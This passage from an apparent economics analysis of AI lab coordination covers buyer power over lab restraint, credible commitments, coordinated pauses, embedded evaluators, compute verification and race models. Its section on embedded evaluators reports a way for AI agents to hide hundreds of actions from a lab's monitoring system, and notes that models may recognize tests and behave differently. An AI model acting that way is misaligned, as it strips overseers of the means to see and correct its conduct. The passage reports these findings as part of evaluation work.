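δ⁴ ≥ 40/60, or δ ≥ (2/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.90.

It makes no difference whether the buyers pay up front or in installments.

The arithmetic is the same as for a cheat whose rivals take four periods to notice, but the remedy here would be shorter contracts rather than verification. Verification helps when rivals would otherwise be slow to learn of a defection. Here they may read about it on the day of the award and still be unable to retaliate, because the customers have no business left to give them until the next round.

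### Splitting the order

A buyer can also divide a contract among several suppliers, usually so that no single supplier can hold out for better terms. But *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) concludes that when suppliers know one another's costs, split awards show strong collusive features, even though they divide production efficiently.

In a hypothetical example, two suppliers can each produce a whole order at a cost of 100, or half of it at a cost of 40 because half doesn't strain its capacity. If the buyer accepts only bids for the whole order, competition drives the price to 100. If it also accepts bids for halves, each supplier can ask 120 for the whole and 60 for a half. The buyer then splits the order and pays 120, and each supplier makes 20. The suppliers have shared the market and raised the price without communicating, and neither would gain by changing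 its bid. Undercutting on the whole order would earn a supplier slightly less than 20, and asking more than 60 for a half would lead the buyer to give the whole order to one supplier for 120.

Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, point out that each supplier can veto a split by bidding very high for its share, so a split needs both suppliers' cooperation. A split doesn't necessarily hurt the buyer. Anton and Yao (1989) explain that the buyer may prefer one anyway because of its effect on suppliers' earlier investment. *Split-award procurement auctions with uncertain scale economies* (2009) sets out conditions under which the buyer and the suppliers are all better off than under a winner-take-all award, and compares the model's predictions with bids from a US defense procurement.

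Splitting an award among several labs can protect restraint. If the largest customers never buy so much from one lab that it earns more than 50 in a period, the critical discount factor falls to 0.5, as it did when a chip shortage limited the defector. But a buyer already running several labs' models can quickly drop any one of them. A lab that refuses a use on its own is therefore in a weaker position than if it were the only supplier, and its rivals need only expand their existing contracts.

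### Paying the first lab to break ranks

In all of these cases the buyer makes every seller the same offer, but it may do better by treating them differently. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies a principal who contracts with several agents when each agent's payoff depends on what the others agree to. Its applications include takeovers and exclusive dealing, and a buyer who wants several labs to drop a restriction is in much the same position as the principal. The divide-and-conquer strategy comes from a later paper, *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003).

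In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025), the principal makes the first agent an offer so good that accepting is best whatever the others do. Given that the first accepts, the second needs a smaller inducement, and so on for the remaining agents.

To see the savings, suppose a lab earns 30 by keeping a restriction if both rivals keep it too, 15 if only one does, and nothing if it holds out alone. A lab that drops the restriction and signs with the buyer earns 10, plus any bonus the buyer offers. Without bonuses, the labs are in a stag hunt. The buyer offers Lab A a bonus of just over 20, so A earns more than 30 by signing and could earn at most 30 by refusing. Lab B can now earn at most 15 by refusing, so a bonus of just over 5 is enough. Lab C would now earn nothing by refusing, so it signs without a bonus.

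The buyer has spent about 25, whereas compensating all three labs for what they gave up would have cost 60. It might even have paid nothing, because each lab prefers 10 to 0 if it expects the others to sign. According to Chan, Segal's two papers differ on what the agents expect. The 1999 paper assumes that they settle on the outcome the principal likes best, and the 2003 paper assumes that they settle on the one it likes least.

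The group as a whole can lose even when the buyer's gain is counted. If having all three labs drop the restriction is worth 40 to this buyer, it will pay 25 in bonuses to make that happen. The labs' earnings before bonuses then fall from 90 to 30, leaving the four parties together worse off by 20. Segal (1999) shows more generally that when each agent who signs harms those who haven't, the principal tends to sign up more agents than would be best for the whole group.

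The order in which a buyer approaches the labs also matters. In Chan's application to networks, the principal starts with agents who care little about what the others do but whose own actions matter a great deal to the others. By analogy, a buyer would begin with the lab that gains least from its rivals' restraint and whose departure from the agreement would hurt those rivals most.

Talking to each other first may not protect the labs from a large buyer. *Contracts and Externalities* assumes that the agents never fail to coordinate, and still finds that an unwelcome principal can succeed by making good offers to several agents at once and then approaching the rest one by one.

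Keeping offers secret seems to be a better defense. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can work when every agent sees all the offers. They can't arise when each agent sees only its own offer and, even if that offer is a surprise, still assumes the others received what it expected. Lab B accepts a low offer only because it knows what A has been offered. If it doesn't know, the buyer has to pay B as if A were still holding out. Segal likewise proves that a principal who can't commit publicly never does better than one who can. But secrecy helps a buyer that wants only one lab to defect, because it delays the other labs' response.

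A large buyer may be able to end an agreement by paying only one lab to defect. In the repeated three-lab example, restraint is worth 40 more to each lab than defection at a discount factor of 0.8, so a single payment of a little over 40 to one lab ends the agreement for all three.

### A buyer that takes sides

A buyer may care about restraint itself as well as about getting a better deal. Suppose a buyer with half of all demand refuses to deal with restrained labs and buys from outside suppliers until some lab drops its restraint. Assume that profits are proportional to demand, that the outside suppliers can handle the orders, that a lab which defects can sell to every customer as before, and that the buyer returns to the labs if they all race. *C* then falls from 30 to 15, while *D* stays at 70 and *N* at 10, so the critical discount factor rises to 55/60, or about 0.92.

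If the same buyer instead refuses to buy from defectors, a lab that breaks the agreement keeps only the other half of the market, so *D* falls to 35 while *C* stays at 30. *N* is again assumed to stay at 10, because once all the labs are racing, the buyer has no restrained lab to choose and has to buy from one that is racing. The critical discount factor drops to 5/25, or 0.20.

| Buyer's share of demand | Threshold if it refuses restrained labs | Threshold if it refuses defectors |
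|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One tenth | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| One quarter | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| One half | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Four sevenths | 0.95 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 0 |

A hostile buyer with two thirds of demand makes restraint worth no more than racing, so no discount factor below 1 can sustain it. A friendly buyer with four sevenths of demand leaves a defector with 30, the same as it would have earned by keeping the agreement, so defection gains nothing even in the first period. A larger buyer seems to have more power to undermine or support restraint, depending on which it wants.

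A buyer's effect also depends on what it can see. In the table, a friendly buyer with a quarter of demand or more moves the threshold further than a hostile one of the same size. But the friendly buyer has to work out which labs have secretly defected, while the hostile buyer only has to notice that a lab has refused it something. If a friendly buyer with half the market recognizes a defector only half the time, the defector's expected profit is 52.5 and the threshold is 0.53, no better than with a buyer half the size that always recognizes defectors. If it recognizes only one defector in ten, it barely lowers the threshold, to 0.65. Detection is less of a problem for use restraint than for pace restraint, because a prohibited sale leaves a customer and a contract as evidence.

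Size also has effects that the buyer doesn't intend. If the friendly buyer with half the market and all the other buyers order for four periods at a time, the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.20, and the critical discount factor returns to about 0.67, its value with no friendly buyer. A government that writes restraint into its tenders could therefore cancel the effect by signing long contracts.

The hostile buyer depends on suppliers outside the agreement. If those suppliers have nothing it can use, refusing to buy from the labs hurts the buyer as much as it hurts the labs, and they may doubt that the buyer will follow through.

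### Will the buyer keep its word?

A buyer's size doesn't settle that doubt. Inderst and Montez (2019) argue that size tends to make buyer and seller more dependent on each other, because it leaves both with worse alternatives. A lab that loses a large customer has few other places to sell so much, and the customer has to find another supplier with enough computing power to serve an entire government.

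Suppose a buyer's benefit per period is 50 from restrained labs, 40 from outside suppliers, and 60 from the same labs without restraint. If it boycotts the labs, it loses 10 a period until they give in and gains 10 a period afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.8, the boycott is worthwhile if the labs give in within three periods, but not if they last four. Labs that know this have a reason to try to hold out. A longer boycott can be worthwhile for a buyer that has better outside suppliers or is more patient.

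The friendly buyer has a harder promise to keep, because it must refuse a defector that offers a better model. Buying that model would bring it 60 a period instead of 50. If the purchase starts a race among all the labs from the next period on, the buyer has to weigh the gain of 10 a period against the harm from the race. At a discount factor of 0.8, refusing is worthwhile only if the buyer puts that harm above 12.5 a period. It must also believe that refusing will prevent the race. A state that expects foreign labs to race regardless has little reason to refuse, however much it fears the outcome.

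The buyer faces the same problem as the labs, since it too would give something up now to gain in later periods. It can make its promise harder to break by writing it into published tender rules or law, though a later government can usually change either.

A buyer that uses its countervailing power to push down the price may also lose its ability to enforce restraint. Snyder mentions a 1981 argument by Klein and Leffler about buyers who threaten a boycott to keep quality high. The threat works only if a seller would save less by cutting quality than it would lose in profit on repeat sales. Suppose a lab could save 10 once by skimping on safety work, after which the buyer would find out and never return. At a discount factor of 0.8, the threat deters the lab only if it makes a profit of at least 2.5 a period from this buyer. If the buyer has bargained the lab's profit below that level, the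 threat no longer protects safety.

### Sponsoring a new supplier

Large buyers can bring in new suppliers instead of relying on the ones they find. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a practice from defense procurement in which the government first contracts with the developer of a system, then brings in a second source to bid against it for the remaining production. The developer has an advantage because its costs have fallen with experience. The government may still want the second bidder, even one with higher costs, because it puts pressure on the developer.

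The same threat is available to a buyer that could build for itself. Snyder lists it among the rival explanations for why large buyers pay less, and credits it to a 1987 paper by Katz. It favors large buyers because the main cost of building is fixed. Suppose restraint by the labs costs a customer 10 a period for each unit of its demand, which is worth 50 per unit at a discount factor of 0.8, and that developing a model without the restriction costs 200. Customers with fewer than four units will put up with the restraint, and those with more will build. (This ignores the time it takes to build and assumes that the result is as good as the labs' models, which is generous.)

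The labs can respond by relaxing the restriction until building no longer pays. For a customer with eight units, they would have to cut the cost of restraint from 10 to 5 a period. The threat of building therefore limits how much the labs can withhold from a buyer, and the limit halves when the buyer doubles in size. For frontier models the limit may still be high, because the fixed cost is enormous and the buyer needs researchers as well as money.

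Once the new supplier has been paid for, it has a reason to look for other customers, so it takes business from the restrained labs even if the buyer later settles its dispute with them. Whether the supplier joins the agreement depends partly on its sponsor. A state that paid for a lab to get around a restriction is unlikely to want that lab to adopt it. But a state could also sponsor a supplier on condition that it meets a safety standard. The state would then have an alternative to buying from a defector, which would make the promise to refuse defectors easier to keep.

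### When a state can compel the sale

The buyers discussed so far have had to accept a seller's refusal. Some states can instead compel firms to sell, as the United States can under the Defense Production Act. None of the models above includes this power, but they suggest what it would change.

A state can compel a lab without issuing an order. Suppose a lab values keeping a restriction at 20, counting the reactions of its staff and other customers. If the state offers 12 for dropping it, the lab refuses. Now suppose the state will respond to a refusal by issuing an order with probability *q*, and the courts would uphold that order, leaving the lab with only 2. Refusing is then worth 20(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, which is less than 12 once *q* exceeds about 44 percent. Above that threshold, the lab signs what looks like an ordinary contract, and outsiders cannot tell how much the threat influenced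 its decision.

If a member of the agreement supplies the state because it was forced to, punishing it would be pointless, and the other labs could sensibly keep refusing other buyers. But a lab that wants the business could claim to have been forced, or quietly invite an order. If its rivals excuse every such claim, labs can use the excuse to defect, just as cartel members could if their rivals always accepted bad luck as an excuse. A public order would help the other labs because they could check it.

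An order that binds every lab equally ends their restraint towards that one customer, but it gives none of them a reason to start a race, because no lab gains on the others by complying. An order to one lab alone might give them a reason if the work brings that lab money or experience that the others don't get.

Compulsion should also be more effective against use restraint than against pace restraint. A state can demand a model that a lab has already trained. It is much harder to see how it could order researchers to make discoveries sooner, or know whether they were trying. The order also doesn't reach a foreign lab outside the state's jurisdiction. A lab that expects compulsion can therefore decline to build the capability, which a lab facing an ordinary customer wouldn't need to do. It would then lose every sale the capability would have brought, including the ones it had no objection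 to.

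## How a lab can make a promise of restraint credible

When a buyer can pay a lab to drop a restriction, the lab's rivals have good reason to doubt that it will keep its word. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a promise binds its maker if, when the time comes to keep it, breaking it would be impossible or would leave the maker worse off. Such a promise is called a credible commitment, and people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom to make one. One of Schelling's examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. Without that right, a company could hardly borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could enforce its promises.

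In the three-lab example, with a discount factor of 0.5, holding back is worth 60 to a lab and defecting is worth 80, so its rivals shouldn't believe a bare promise. A penalty of 20 would remove the gain from defecting and make the promise believable, provided the rivals always detect a defection. If they detect it with probability *m*, and an undetected defector faces no consequences, the penalty has to be at least 40/*m* − 20. That is 60 when *m* is 0.5 and 380 when *m* is 0.1. A penalty of 380 is more than six times what the whole agreement is worth to the lab, which may be unable to pay it. Making a breach easier to detect can therefore make a promise more credible than raising the penalty would.

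### Ways to bind a lab

| Device | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Anyone, if it concerns a release; mostly staff, if it concerns training | Reputation with staff, customers and regulators |
| Contract term | The other party | Damages, if the other party wants to enforce the term |
| Charter or board | Directors and sometimes shareholders | A fight with the board, or a lawsuit |
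| Restriction trained into the model | Whoever can test that version of the model | Retraining, and the reaction if word gets out |
| Outside auditor | The auditor, as far as its access goes | A critical report |
| Pledge conditional on rivals | Nobody, until the rivals act | Nothing, until the rivals act |

A lab's reputation may do more to make its promises credible than it seems to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a lab that abandoned a popular safety practice would lose recruits to its rivals, at least while good researchers are scarce. But he is describing his own company, and a lab can also rewrite a pledge instead of breaking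 it.

A contract term binds one party only if the other is willing to enforce it. If a lab's contract with a government forbids some use of the model, the term restrains the government, and the government won't sue if the lab waives it. Rival labs would object, but they aren't parties to the contract. A contract among the labs would solve this problem if antitrust law allowed it.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed, so it is hard to name an event that would prove a breach. To enforce a charter, a board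 must also be able to withstand pressure from staff and investors. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power.

A restriction trained into a model takes more work to lift than one written in a policy. The lab has to train the model further or maintain a second version without the restriction, and either involves staff who may object or tell outsiders. Both options still cost far less than training the original model, so the restriction makes a breach slower and more likely to be exposed, but not impossible. Rivals can test the version that the public uses, but not one that runs on a government's closed network.

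### A pause triggered by a failed test

Most pledges leave it unclear when exactly a lab has to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarizes their scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
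3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, the developers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first, labs make no commitment, and only public pressure moves them to pause. In the second, labs sign a contract with one another to have a third party test their models, report failures and pause. In the third, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells each lab when to stop. In the fourth, the law requires the pause. Felstead considers the contract among labs the riskiest of the four under antitrust law.

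The versions also differ in who learns of a failure first. A lab that runs its own tests must halt its own work if it reports a dangerous capability, so it has an incentive to test gently or late. With a shared auditor, the lab no longer decides how rigorously or when to test. Rivals can also respond sooner, and a failed test is much less ambiguous than an unexpectedly strong model.

All the versions share a weakness. Developers pause only models similar to the one that failed, and a lab a year behind may not have such a model yet. That lab can keep going until it does, so the leader loses part of its lead by finding the danger first. Leaders may therefore resist the scheme more than followers, although followers will face the same tests when they catch up.

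### How pause pledges have fared

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training for six months. Felstead notes that the letter gathered tens of thousands of signatures but that no lab paused. The letter gave no lab reason to think that the others would stop.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic changed the policy openly, so nobody could accuse it of cheating, but rivals could learn from the change how long a unilateral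 promise may last. Any harm to its reputation did not prevent Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion when it went public that November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. According to Felstead, Anthropic also thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

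The stag hunt table shows why a lab might make such a conditional pledge. A lab that pauses only after its rival has paused gets 4 if the rival pauses and 3 if it doesn't. Pausing outright gets 4 or 0 in the same two cases, and pressing on always gets 3. The pledge does at least as well as either alternative in both cases, so it is rational whatever the lab believes about its rival.

But suppose both labs make the pledge. Each waits to see the other stop, so neither does, and both go on earning 3, even though both are sincere and would prefer 4. A lab that fully trusted the other's pledge could stop first, but it would earn nothing until the other accepted its evidence and followed. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect for everyone on the same day, once enough countries have ratified. For labs, a shared auditor could announce that the condition had been met.

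A condition can also be too demanding. If four rivals each have an 80 percent chance of joining a pause, and decide independently, the chance that all four join is about 41 percent. If there is also an even chance that nobody can verify the pause, that falls to about 20 percent. Anthropic's wording also leaves it room not to pause, since "we expect that we would" is a forecast of its own behavior, and Anthropic would presumably judge whether its rivals had really stopped.

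Who decides whether a threshold has been met already matters for Anthropic's own policy. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had been less sure of the company's earlier assessments. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If such a threshold triggered a pause, the pause could begin in July or in November, depending on whose assessment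 counted.

According to UA.News, Amodei announced in an essay on November 30 that Anthropic would unilaterally delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by then. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

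Customers will notice if no new model goes on sale, but outsiders can't see when a training run would otherwise have started. Amodei also acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic is a listed company and could be sued for misleading its shareholders, so its announcement is somewhat more credible than a private firm's would be. But six weeks is a small commitment. A lab that is ahead can pause that long on its own with little risk to its lead, so doing so is weak evidence that it would accept a long pause that let others catch up.

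### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that labs admit embedded evaluators, who come from an independent organization and work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. Altman promised to match him. Earlier evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such tests miss. A model may do harm while the lab is using it internally, long before release. A lab's procedures can be at fault, for example if its monitoring doesn't cover every internal use. And a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

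METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, each sent one researcher to OpenAI that summer for a pilot review of its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the groups could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

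Rivals in an agreement on pace would want to know how fast a lab is moving. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three recent unreleased models and learned when Anthropic had finished training each. METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from the public models alone that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. An evaluator with as much access as METR had could probably tell whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down.

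Convincing rivals is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would give others a roadmap. Rivals need the redacted evidence most, but they can't see it and have to take METR's word.

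This study was separate from the embedding Amodei had promised, which began in October. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrower questions and need approval to publish.

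OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

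No evaluator yet has the job of comparing how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are moving and telling each about the other. METR now works at both companies, as the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR's team at Anthropic is sealed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. At OpenAI, METR looks for misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run and tests the monitoring, but does not have the task of assessing pace.

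Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares evaluators such as METR to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though the company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. The labs also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group.

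Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators are less likely to hear of a breach, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

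### Verifying training runs

An evaluator inside a lab can still miss a training run in a data center that the lab hasn't disclosed. Most research on detecting such runs is about agreements between states, but companies would need many of the same tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out three tasks: finding the computers, showing that known computers aren't carrying out a large training run, and showing that the results of a safety test are genuine. It focuses on limits on computing power because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify a more direct standard.

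Inspectors are the most widely accepted tool. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, and seven include on-site inspectors. Only four include cryptographic proof of training, which would let outsiders check a lab's account of a declared run afterward.

Ideally, a lab's chips would produce proof of what they had done without revealing the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can provide evidence of which program is running in it. In principle, it could show that a training run stayed below a limit on computing power or didn't use a prohibited dataset. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current versions for AI chips don't support work spread across several chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has indicated that it will add broader support in a future generation.

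Two parties that distrust each other may not trust each other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world. A fingerprint of the traffic gives raw evidence of how the computers are being used, but inspectors would still have to work out whether the lab had complied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for combinations of methods, including whistleblower protection, that compensate for one another's weaknesses.

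An agreement on pace needs people who can interpret a lab's research as well as equipment that can measure its training runs, because even a perfect record of computing power would miss some progress. METR was confident that the speedup at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI itself. A cap on computing power would still make some research impossible, but inspectors who only counted chips would not have noticed this speedup. They would also find that Anthropic had kept its six-week delay while its smaller experiments went on.

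### Why a buyer may dislike a binding promise

At a discount factor of 0.8, a buyer in the three-lab example could end an agreement by paying one lab a little over 40. If that lab were also certain to face a penalty of 60 for defecting, the buyer would have to pay more than 100. This is why a restriction that the lab can't quietly lift reassures its rivals, and why a buyer that wants full control of the model will dislike it.

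A credible promise may also help the lab in negotiations. Suppose a government gets a benefit of 60 from an unrestricted model, 50 from a restricted one and 40 from an outside supplier. If it thinks the lab will give in, it holds out for the unrestricted model. If it is sure the lab can't, its best choice is to accept the restricted one. But Schelling pointed out that both sides can bind themselves in this way. The government can adopt a rule against buying any model whose supplier limits its use. If neither side can then back down, the government ends up with 40 and the lab loses the sale, even though both would have preferred a deal on restricted terms.

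A buyer may object to a restriction the lab can't lift for better reasons than bargaining. A defense ministry can't foresee everything it will need, and a model trained to refuse some requests could do so in the middle of an operation, when nobody has time to change it. But a lab that is free to lift a restriction is usually free to add one too. A buyer that mainly wants predictability may therefore prefer a narrow restriction, fixed for the life of the contract, to a supplier that can change its restrictions, though a buyer that accepts no limits will be satisfied with neither.

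A lab could try to satisfy both its rivals and its customer by promising to lift a restriction only after giving public notice. The rivals would have time to respond, and the customer would know that the restriction wasn't permanent. Such a promise works for ordinary business but not for secret government work. If a lab secretly lifts a restriction for a state, only the lab and the state know, and neither has a reason to disclose a change they both wanted. Customer data is also among the few things that METR's team at Anthropic can't see. The evaluators that labs have let in so far can therefore tell rivals much more about how a model was trained than about what a government is doing with it.

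## Models of an AI race, with and without choosy users

An embedded evaluator could make a race more dangerous by telling labs how far their rivals had got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches this result in a model where several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

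### More rivals and more information

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

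s = μ / (en),

or full safety if this is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter to it.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level *s* low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake. To win, a runner-up that trails by Δ would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. It would get *s* − Δ by doing so and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win, so it lets the leader win only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. When Δ is small, the leader has to take a large risk to stay ahead.

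For μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against more competitors. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

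Information about rivals can be dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams choose only once, so it just shows them how close the race is. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since their firms can respond to a breach that they see. An evaluator might avoid the danger and still help sustain restraint by reporting only whether a lab was keeping its promise, not how good its models were. That would be easier for a promise about safety tests than for one about pace, because reporting compliance with a promise about pace reveals some of the lab's progress.

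Gan estimates how much extra rivals raise the risk of catastrophe. He starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs race through the last stage before superhuman AI research in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff, the same stage would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

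### Safe conduct that does not spread

The players in these models calculate their best choice, whereas players in evolutionary game theory copy whoever is doing better, which may be closer to how companies pick up one another's habits. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies evolutionary game theory to a race of many rounds with a large prize at the end. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move at speed *s*, which is above 1, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose everything.

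If the race is short, the prize outweighs anything the developers earn during it. Their average payoffs per round, as a share of the prize divided by the number of rounds in a full-length race, are then roughly as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

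p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favors safe conduct only if it does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1/2 > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between the two thresholds, safe conduct is best for all the developers but doesn't spread. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78, and the payoffs show that it contains two different games.

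| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Best for all developers | What imitation favors | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Safe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Stag hunt |

Trust between developers could therefore keep them acting safely in the third row but not in the second. The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe one, who then wins.

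The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar pattern. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is always unsafe has an expected payoff of 121.6 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, while a player who is always safe gets 59. Always being safe is therefore a best reply to a safe rival only if the maximum risk is at least 51.5 percent, although mutual safety gives a higher payoff than mutual risk-taking once that risk exceeds 13 percent. Mutual risk-taking is also an equilibrium at any maximum risk up to 92.1 percent.

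In both models, unconditional safety can persist on its own only if a developer thinks unsafe work will more likely than not end in disaster. Both models leave out harm to people outside the industry. Counting it would widen the range in which safe conduct is best but doesn't spread.

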